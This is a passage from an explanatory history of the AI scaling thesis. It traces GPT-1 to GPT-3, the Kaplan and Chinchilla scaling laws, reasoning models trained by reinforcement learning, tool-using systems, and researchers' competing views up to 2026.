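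GPT-1 convinced Amodei about language. He told Patel that a network trained to predict text was "sort of halfway to everywhere". GPT-1 was easy to fine-tune, which was real progress on transfer, one of the gaps Sutskever had listed in 2017.

GPT-1 could also do a few tasks with no fine-tuning. To judge a film review, the researchers added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the network assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. It was right about 80% of the time. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pre-training, and OpenAI concluded that there was a lot of room to improve with more compute and data.

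### GPT-2 and the breadth of the web

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that GPT-1 generalised poorly because it was trained on novels, which are a small and peculiar part of everything people write. Getting better at predicting fiction did not make a model much better at predicting other kinds of text. He said models began to generalise well only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages.

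In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained why training on varied text should help. Web pages contain many tasks along with their solutions. A newspaper article may quote a politician in French and then give the English, so a network that predicts the English words well has to translate. Other pages contain questions and answers, or summaries of long texts. A sufficiently varied collection of pages therefore gives a network practice at many tasks without anyone labelling examples.

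The quality of the pages also mattered. The team looked at Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, and found much of it unintelligible. Instead, they collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and filtered for quality by keeping only links with at least three points from other users. This left 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

The team trained models of four sizes on these pages. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. The table gives their scores on two tests without fine-tuning.

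| Model | Last word of a passage | Missing noun in a children's book |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million weights | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Earlier best | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| People | over 95% | 96% |

Size clearly helped on the first test, though GPT-2 scored only 52.7% before the researchers added a filter that ruled out very common words as answers. All four models were trained on the same pages, so the table can't show the effect of broader training data. Testing Amodei's account would require comparing models of equal size trained on books and on web pages. He remembers such measurements inside OpenAI. The published results for the sentiment network offer some support, since it did well on reviews and badly on descriptions of pictures.

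GPT-2 set records on seven of eight collections of text without training on any of them specifically. At answering questions about a passage, it also matched three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But Amodei told a16z that its translations were almost worse than using a dictionary to replace each word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) noted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and usually took a few tries to produce a good sample. Its predictions were still improving when training stopped, so a larger model or a longer run would probably do better.

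### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It published only the smallest version, which was about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called this an experiment and said, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

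In May OpenAI released the 345-million-weight version and began sharing the larger ones with selected research partners. It released a version about half the full size in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and 14 co-authors, explains that OpenAI spaced out the releases so it could study the risks and benefits of one model before releasing a bigger one.

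The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and OpenAI reported that they also held back its large versions. By November others had released language models bigger than GPT-2, but OpenAI said it was completing its staged release partly to give later developers a test case.

This outcome is unsurprising under the 2017 thesis. If a model's abilities come mainly from published methods and a lot of compute, secrecy delays rivals only until they have paid for the compute. OpenAI had said at the start that some researchers could reproduce its results, and it hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

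### The scaling laws of January 2020

GPT-2's four sizes showed a trend. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned it into formulas that OpenAI could use for planning. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had fitted similar curves in 2017, mainly against the amount of data and before the transformer was in wide use. The OpenAI team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and varied the size, the data and the compute separately. When neither data nor training time was the limit, loss depended on the number of weights N as follows:

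L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The count leaves out the weights that represent vocabulary and position. Using ten times as many weights multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which reduces it by about 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion weights and 1.93 for 15 billion. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the right next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 10%, and a loss of 1.93 means a probability of about 14%.

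At this rate, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. By the equivalent formulas, ten times the data would lower the loss by 20%, and ten times the compute would lower it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening at the upper end, although they must flatten eventually.

The shape of a transformer had little effect on its loss. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of another with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of weights. This fits Amodei's claim that clever techniques matter little, but only among variations of one good design. The team also tried LSTMs, which did about as well as transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later.

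The most influential result concerned how to spend a budget. Each weight takes about six arithmetic operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A laboratory with ten times the compute could train a model ten times larger, use ten times as much text, or do something in between. Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was best to train a very large one and stop well before it had learned all it could. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this advice led to models as big as GPT-3.

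The formulas also changed the financial argument, because a laboratory could now estimate from cheap experiments how well an expensive model would predict text. In 2017, Sutskever could offer Musk only examples and intuition. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that the trends would continue for models costing up to $10 billion.

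### GPT-3

In May 2020 Tom Brown and 30 colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from the web. At six operations per weight for each token, training would take 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days given in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

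| Model | Date | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment network | April 2017 | about 80 million | 38 GB of product reviews |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 5 GB of books, read about 100 times |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages |

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A user could type three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model would supply the French. GPT-2 had shown traces of this ability, but GPT-3 did it well enough to be useful, on tasks as different as unscrambling anagrams and answering trivia questions. On the test of predicting a passage's last word, it scored 86.4% after seeing some examples, compared with GPT-2's 63.2%. Its results on addition problems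 were more uneven.

| Numbers to add | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% |
| Three digits | 80% |
| Four digits | 26% |
| Five digits | 9% |

Amodei told a16z that GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs surprised him most. OpenAI had made no effort to teach it to do so. Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the web text it was trained on, yet the model could produce short programs that were unlikely to exist anywhere online. He concluded that a larger model trained on a larger share of code would be much better at programming.

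GPT-3 was the best evidence so far for the strict form of the thesis, that known methods are enough once compute and data increase. Its main ingredients were next-word prediction, the transformer and an ordinary form of gradient descent, and all three were public by the summer of 2017. But somebody still had to discover that this combination was the one worth scaling, and OpenAI's leaders had expected to scale self-play instead. GPT-3 was also far below human level at many tasks, including adding five-digit numbers, which a child can do with pencil and paper.

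### Loss and abilities

The thesis is about what a system can do, but the scaling laws predict loss, which is only loosely related to ability. Kaplan's formula gives an 18% difference in loss between GPT-3 and a smaller model of 13 billion weights that Brown and colleagues trained alongside it. Nobody could have predicted from that difference that the smaller model would get about half of its two-digit sums right and GPT-3 would get all of them.

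One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it assigns to those answers from 1% to 90%. It has practically learned arithmetic, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00045. Predicting commas slightly better could reduce the loss by the same amount.

The way a test is scored can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 59%. Amodei similarly told Patel that the probability a model gives to the correct sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model produces it. He compared loss to the average weather, which forecasters can predict much better than the weather on a particular day.

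If every sudden ability comes from a gradual rise in the probability a model gives to the right answer, researchers can see it coming by tracking that probability instead of counting right answers. But they may get no warning if some abilities appear because the network has switched to a new internal procedure. Amodei said he didn't know which explanation was true of addition. Either way, a laboratory in 2020 could be fairly confident that a larger model would predict text better without knowing whether it could plan a project or do original science.

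### The 2022 correction

OpenAI's advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data turned out to be wrong. After training over 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) that size and data should grow at the same rate, each in proportion to the square root of compute.

| With ten times the compute | Increase in weights | Increase in text |
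|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%.

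The result implies training on about 20 tokens for every weight, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. For the compute OpenAI used to train it, the formula gives a model of about 51 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, so GPT-3 was more than three times too large. By 2023 Amodei was using the square-root rule himself when he explained to a16z why models would not become much more expensive to run.

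Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to OpenAI's training schedule. Training steps normally shrink towards zero by the end of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used one schedule of fixed length. A model measured partway through such a schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ended there, which distorted the comparison between long and short runs. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the disagreement and traced it mainly to other details, including whether the compute count includes the network's last layer.

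The correction did not change the central finding that loss falls smoothly with compute. But it showed that a law fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion weights could lead to expensive mistakes when applied to a model 100 times larger. It also made text more valuable, because the amount needed for training now grew in proportion to model size.

### What people believed in 2019 and 2020

Amodei was less certain at the time than his later reputation suggests. He told Patel that when he put the odds of success at 50/50 in 2019, he was claiming only that it was much more likely than others believed. He did not define exactly what would count as success, so no one can score the forecast.

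He told Patel in 2023 that GPT-3 seemed to have captured the essence of language, and that in 2020 he had wondered whether reinforcement learning would be a better use of compute than a still larger model. Pre-training on more text kept producing gains, which he counted among the things he had failed to foresee.

Many people outside OpenAI were unimpressed. Amodei said some looked at GPT-2 and saw a bot that translated badly. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen described researchers' reaction to GPT-3 as remarkably muted. Some thought such models were already too expensive. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and replied that governments and large companies could easily afford 100 times more.

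Branwen defined the scaling hypothesis as the view that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. This view is close to the strict form of the 2017 thesis. He had expected the scaling curves to bend at around 100 billion weights, but they had not bent by GPT-3, which was well past that size.

Branwen argued that networks learn only as much as they need to predict their training text. A small network trained on a little text can do well by memorising, and memorising thousands of sums may take no more room than learning to add. But no network can memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough varied text the most compact way to predict the answers is to learn addition itself. GPT-3's results suggest that it had only partly learned the general procedure, since its accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit addition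 to 9% on five-digit addition. Branwen attributed some of its errors to the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, which hides the individual digits. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, a forecast that proved wrong.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most basic objection in July 2020, arguing in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when one of the islanders is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

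What the octopus can learn depends largely on how much text it has read. Two people's small talk contains little about bears, but the web includes accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears. A model could learn from these how bears and spears behave without ever seeing either. Anyone can check whether the model gives useful advice, though no test score will settle the philosophical question of whether what it learned counts as meaning.

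In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 and found that it often failed their tests of everyday reasoning. In one of their stories, someone pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The mistake suggests that GPT-3 did not understand what juice is. Marcus and Davis chose their examples to expose weaknesses, so the examples do not show how often GPT-3 failed in general.

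### The departures that founded Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. *The making of Anthropic* names the company's seven co-founders as Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Four of them had worked on the scaling laws paper. Within about a year, OpenAI lost that paper's two lead authors and the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

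Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling alone was not enough. He had explained the second belief to Patel that August, saying that predicting text teaches a model facts about the world, but nothing in the training determines what the model should value, so good values are not guaranteed to appear as it grows.

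OpenAI's leaders accepted the first belief, so the thesis itself did not cause the split. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group did not feel the leaders were taking the consequences seriously enough, but he declined to go into detail. His account may be biased because he runs a competitor, and OpenAI had funded his group's work on human preferences and debate.

The new company still had to buy compute. Anjney Midha, an investor whom Amodei called for advice, recalled in the a16z interview that Amodei said they could probably get by with $500 million, about 100 times what it had cost to train GPT-3. Amodei had at first said just "$500", and Midha offered to look for $500,000 before Amodei explained that he meant millions.

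## Data limits, reasoning models and outside tools, 2021 to 2026

Amodei had concluded from GPT-3 that a model trained on more code would be much better at programming. OpenAI's Codex, published in July 2021, proved him right. It had 12 billion weights, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI had trained it further on public code. It solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

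Laboratories kept scaling up pre-training over the next five years. They also trained models on people's judgements of the models' answers, then on problems whose answers a program could check, and gave the models access to ordinary software. Each addition made it harder to say whether the result was still a neural network alone.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In 2017 Christiano and Amodei had tried preference learning on backflips. OpenAI began by applying the same method to a language model's answers. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used for pre-training. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained with the same method.

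GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a question may continue with five more questions. Preference training taught the small model to answer, which doesn't mean that it knew more. But in this case a better objective clearly did more for users than a hundredfold increase in size, which fits Amodei's list of factors better than Sutskever's 95%.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a success for scaling in the older sense. OpenAI accurately forecast its final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute, so at least one ability was predictable too. Because OpenAI kept the model's size, data and training method secret, outsiders could no longer work out how much of an improvement came from scale.

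### The supply of text

Under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model needs about 20 tokens of text for every weight. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. That is enough for a model of 15 trillion weights, and training it would take

6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

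or about 2,700 times the 10²⁵ that Patel quoted for GPT-4. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, laboratories will get there around 2028. Villalobos and colleagues put the date between 2026 and 2032. Other researchers found that a model can read the same text about four times with little loss of benefit, which would buy roughly two more years.

Sutskever drew wide attention to the limited supply of data in December 2024, in a talk at NeurIPS, where he was accepting a prize for his 2014 translation paper. He said that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted that pre-training as people knew it would end.

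GPT-4.5, released two months later, seemed to support his view. OpenAI called it the company's largest model yet. Karpathy, who had tried it early, said that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pre-training compute. The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
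|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics | 9% | 37% | 87% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row, so scaling had not stopped working. But developers had to pay 15 to 30 times as much for it, and a much smaller model easily beat it at mathematics. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers within five months. The scaling laws had predicted modest gains, since in Kaplan's formula ten times the compute lowers loss by only 11%. But OpenAI now had a cheaper way to improve some of the same scores. That method could not supply the factual knowledge measured in the first row, because a model has to learn facts from text and a small model has less room for them.

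Pre-training continued too, and Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that it was still producing gains. In April, according to Buntz, Brockman explained that a better pre-trained model makes every later step of training easier because it starts out making fewer mistakes. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in July 2017, and it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on more than 100,000. In an interview summarised by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, Brockman said it was the first time the company had used so many.

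Laboratories also got more out of the text they had. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tested public data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had done more to improve pre-training. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that data explained more of the progress. The main improvements were better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text (text written by models). Public data sets may lag behind those the big companies use privately, but the result supports the importance Amodei gave to data quality. It also suggests that counting tokens is a poor way to predict when the supply of text will run out.

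### How a reasoning model learns

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. In his 2024 talk, Sutskever recalled assuming ten years earlier that, because real neurons are slow, a ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. The comparison between artificial and real neurons is loose, and even if it holds, the argument does not cover tasks that take a person longer, such as a proof that takes an hour.

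Writing down intermediate steps lets a model do more calculation, as in the SCAN experiment, but there people had supplied the method. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, had learned by reinforcement learning to produce useful steps for itself. OpenAI published few details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own procedure for a model called R1-Zero:

1. Take a pre-trained model and give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a numerical answer or a piece of code that must pass certain tests.
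2. Have the model write 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning.
3. Mark each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A small extra reward goes to attempts in the required format.)
4. Work out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

5. Make every token of the better attempts more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely, with a limit on each change like the one in PPO.

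Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training pushes the model strongly towards the few right attempts. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, but if checking results tends to lead to right answers, the model learns to check its results.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, and its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to review its work and try other approaches. Its attempts also switched between languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained R1, its released model, on some well-written examples.

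The procedure fails if all 16 attempts are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but one that succeeds once in a million tries will almost never learn anything. This is why Karpathy's agents made no progress in 2016 by pressing keys at random, and why pre-training had to come first, to give the model a reasonable chance of finding a good answer.

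Even then, the model learns slowly for the amount of work it does. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts before it receives one grade for the whole solution. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the grade carries about a hundredth of a bit on average, whereas in pre-training every token brings a correction. Sutskever expected laboratories to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

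The success of these models partly supports what OpenAI expected in 2017. Reinforcement learning did produce large gains, but the models trained on fixed sets of problems instead of competing with other agents, and they had first learned to predict text. This is good evidence for the broad form of the thesis, since the change was in how the same sort of network was trained. It is weaker evidence for the strict form, because researchers needed seven more years to find a way to combine the methods of 2017.

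### Gains from longer thinking

With o1, OpenAI published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the compute spent on answering. In both, accuracy rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute. OpenAI also published results for letting o1 try each problem many times. GPT-4o had scored 12% on the same problems in OpenAI's measurements at the time.

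| Attempts per problem | How the final answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 74% |
| 64 | Most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | Highest mark from a trained scorer | 93% |

Doing a thousand times the work added 19 points, or about 6 for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's next model, o3, improved at a similar rate on ARC, Chollet's test of unfamiliar grid puzzles. With 172 times more compute, its score rose from 76% to 88%, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. The match is partly luck, since the tests are unrelated and no score can pass 100%, but it suggests that users would pay about ten times as much for five more points from longer thinking, and a hundred times as much for ten.

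Performance improved similarly with more training compute. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's and still saw clear gains. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic found the same log-linear pattern on a wide variety of tasks besides mathematics contests. He considers this another example of what he wrote in his memo.

Two studies from 2025 complicate that reading. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing reinforcement learning on language models. Their results followed an S-shaped curve, and some methods levelled off higher than others. In Baidu's 2017 work, by contrast, a better design had only shifted the curve. If the ceiling depends on the method, more compute can't make up for a poor one. Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given hundreds of tries at each problem, pre-trained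 models solved at least as many problems as the versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. In those experiments, reinforcement learning had made the models much more likely to find a solution on the first try, but hadn't extended the range of problems they could solve. The models were fairly small and the training runs short by the standards of the big companies, so the finding may not hold for o3 or its successors.

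The researchers behind o1 told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that it was not better than people, or even earlier models, at every task. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon followed OpenAI in increasing the compute that models use to answer, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

By 2026, waiting time often limited reasoning models. Noam Brown, who helped develop o1, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that performance still rises with thinking time on basically any reasoning test, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. OpenAI therefore runs many agents at once. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which together produced 130 billion tokens. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. Brown said that parallel agents are less efficient than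 a single agent because none of them can see all of the work, and that researchers don't yet have good science on how performance scales with so many agents.

### Are systems with tools still neural networks "alone"?

Meanwhile, companies were connecting their models to ordinary software. By the end of 2023, ChatGPT could search the web and run code. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use a tool, instead of writing rules such as "send all sums to the calculator". When the model writes Python code while reasoning, a separate program runs it and adds the result to the text the model is reading.

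Marcus regards such systems as hybrids, which fits the definition, because a Python interpreter is a hand-written symbolic program. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated the approach he had recommended for decades, since their scores rose when they could run code. The size of that effect varies. On the 2025 AIME, o3 scored 98.4% with Python and 88.9% without it.

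The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, is a better comparison because Google DeepMind entered it two years in a row with quite different systems.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Statement of the problems | Translated by people into formal language | Official text |
| Form of the proofs | Formal, checked by computer | Ordinary language, marked by people |
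| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | The students' own limit, two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 (silver standard) | 35 (gold standard) |

AlphaProof was close to the hybrid that Amodei had described to Wiblin in 2017. A network suggested steps, a search in the style of AlphaZero explored them, and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepted only valid ones. AlphaGeometry 2 joined a language model to a symbolic engine for geometry. A year later Google's Deep Think did better without any of these additions, scoring 35 points. Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints for such problems. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model also scored 35 without tools, but former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked its answers, while the contest's coordinators marked Google's. The 2024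 and 2025 questions differed, and neither company's 2025 system solved the last one. Even so, the 2025 results showed that a network could do mathematics at this level without a proof checker.

Proof checkers then came back into use for longer work. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude in November 2026, only as code for the proof checker Lean. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that the proof also depended on months of guidance from Alpöge and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which was astonishing but did not generalise to much else.

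A written-out version of the proof would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Two organisations that maintain Lean and mathlib confirmed the proof the day after its release, which no human referee could have done in a day, or perhaps at all. Lean was part of the discovery if it rejected thousands of faulty steps along the way, but not if it only confirmed a finished argument that the network and Alpöge had found. Marcus had asked for this information about OpenAI's mathematical results in October, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI had not revealed whether its model wrote each proof in one go or corrected it repeatedly with Lean's help. Without knowing, he wrote, nobody can tell a step towards AGI from clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be checked.

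Defenders of the thesis can answer that people use tools too. Using a computer doesn't give a mathematician a different kind of mind, and OpenAI's definition of AGI compares a system with workers who have calculators and search engines. The innate structure that Marcus asked for in 2018 also went far beyond a calculator, and OpenAI did not build it into o3. The model learned to use Python much as an office worker learns to use a spreadsheet.

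Programs that check answers are also used in training, where they are harder to discount, because R1-Zero could not have learned without one. But that program contains no mathematics beyond the ability to compare two answers. Its role is similar to that of the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero or the simulator used to train the robot hand. Sutskever's plan for self-play relied on programs like these from the beginning, so if a scoring program makes a system a hybrid, the 2017 thesis was never about neural networks alone.

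The designers' share has shrunk in at least one place. According to 卜, Brockman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had spent months writing "skills" to show its models the right way to do things inside the company, but that these became a net burden with Astra because the model found better ways than those people had prescribed. He was promoting a new product, and written instructions are a much weaker kind of structure than Marcus means. Still, the change followed the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, and did so within a single year.

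### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 with 475 responses. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This result concerns only the strict form of the thesis, though news reports often treated it as a verdict on neural networks. A researcher who expects AGI from a neural network with one new learning method should have answered "unlikely". Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "current AI approaches" included reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had been public for only a few months. Another result does count against the broad form, since more than 60% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. However, many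 of the society's members work on symbolic methods, and the survey was published four months before the gold-standard Olympiad results.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and had seen little evidence inconsistent with it. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and about an even chance that it would take only one to three years.

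In April, Brockman estimated that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. By September he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would pass the point where most people would call it AGI. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Brockman and Altman wanted laboratories to agree on how far to go beyond human intelligence and to put safeguards in place before each step.

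Sutskever surprised many people in November 2025 by calling 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that was giving way to another age of research. He told Patel that 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform things. Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder added this clarification to its report, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). His view had changed less than these remarks suggest. He had told Musk in 2017 that important ideas were missing, and he still thinks the answer is a neural network. When Patel raised a technical doubt about value functions, Sutskever replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

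Sutskever has changed his mind about hardware since his emails to Musk. In 2025 he pointed out that AlexNet had needed two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper had used more than 64, and concluded that a laboratory doesn't need the largest computer to prove an idea. The history supports his later view, but his interests have also changed. In 2017 he was asking a donor for machines, and he now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that had raised $3 billion when OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

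LeCun and Sutton are more hostile to language models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun called them a dead end in July 2026. He has founded a company to build world models, which predict the results of actions. Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. But both men's alternatives are learning systems built on neural networks. Of the prominent critics, only Marcus rejects the broad form of the thesis. In a talk at the Royal Society, quoted by Buntz, he said that the mind has parts that work in different ways and that predicting sequences is just one of the things it does. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules.

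Opinions about timing had not converged by late 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, while Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

### Learning from less experience

Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do but guesses that this won't matter. Sutskever thinks it is their main flaw. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but more extreme.

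LeCun's favourite example is learning to drive. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that any teenager can learn in a few hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The usual reply is that evolution did most of a person's training in advance, since the teenager starts with eyes and a sense of motion refined over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but points to mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn both quickly and reliably, so he concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

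That is a good argument against both Marcus and Amodei, since it suggests a better general method of learning rather than built-in knowledge. It isn't decisive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space or quantity, and a student of programming already has language. Sutskever also allows that each neuron may do more computing than people assume, which would make part of the gap a matter of hardware. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them.

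### Learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and it loses whatever it picks up during a conversation unless somebody saves that as text, so it usually doesn't improve over months in a job as an employee does. Patel has tried for years to hand parts of his podcast work to models. He told Amodei that the clips they pick from a transcript are about seven out of ten in quality, but that he has no way to coach them as he would a new editor.

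Amodei answered that a model can learn a lot from the text it is given. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and a coding agent that reads a company's whole codebase gets at once what a new engineer needs months to absorb. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written memory, which few other jobs have. He suggested that six months of experience might need 10 or 100 million tokens, and users report that models perform worse as the text gets longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He thought that known methods might be enough without learning on the job, and that there was a good chance that learning on the job would be solved within a year or two anyway.

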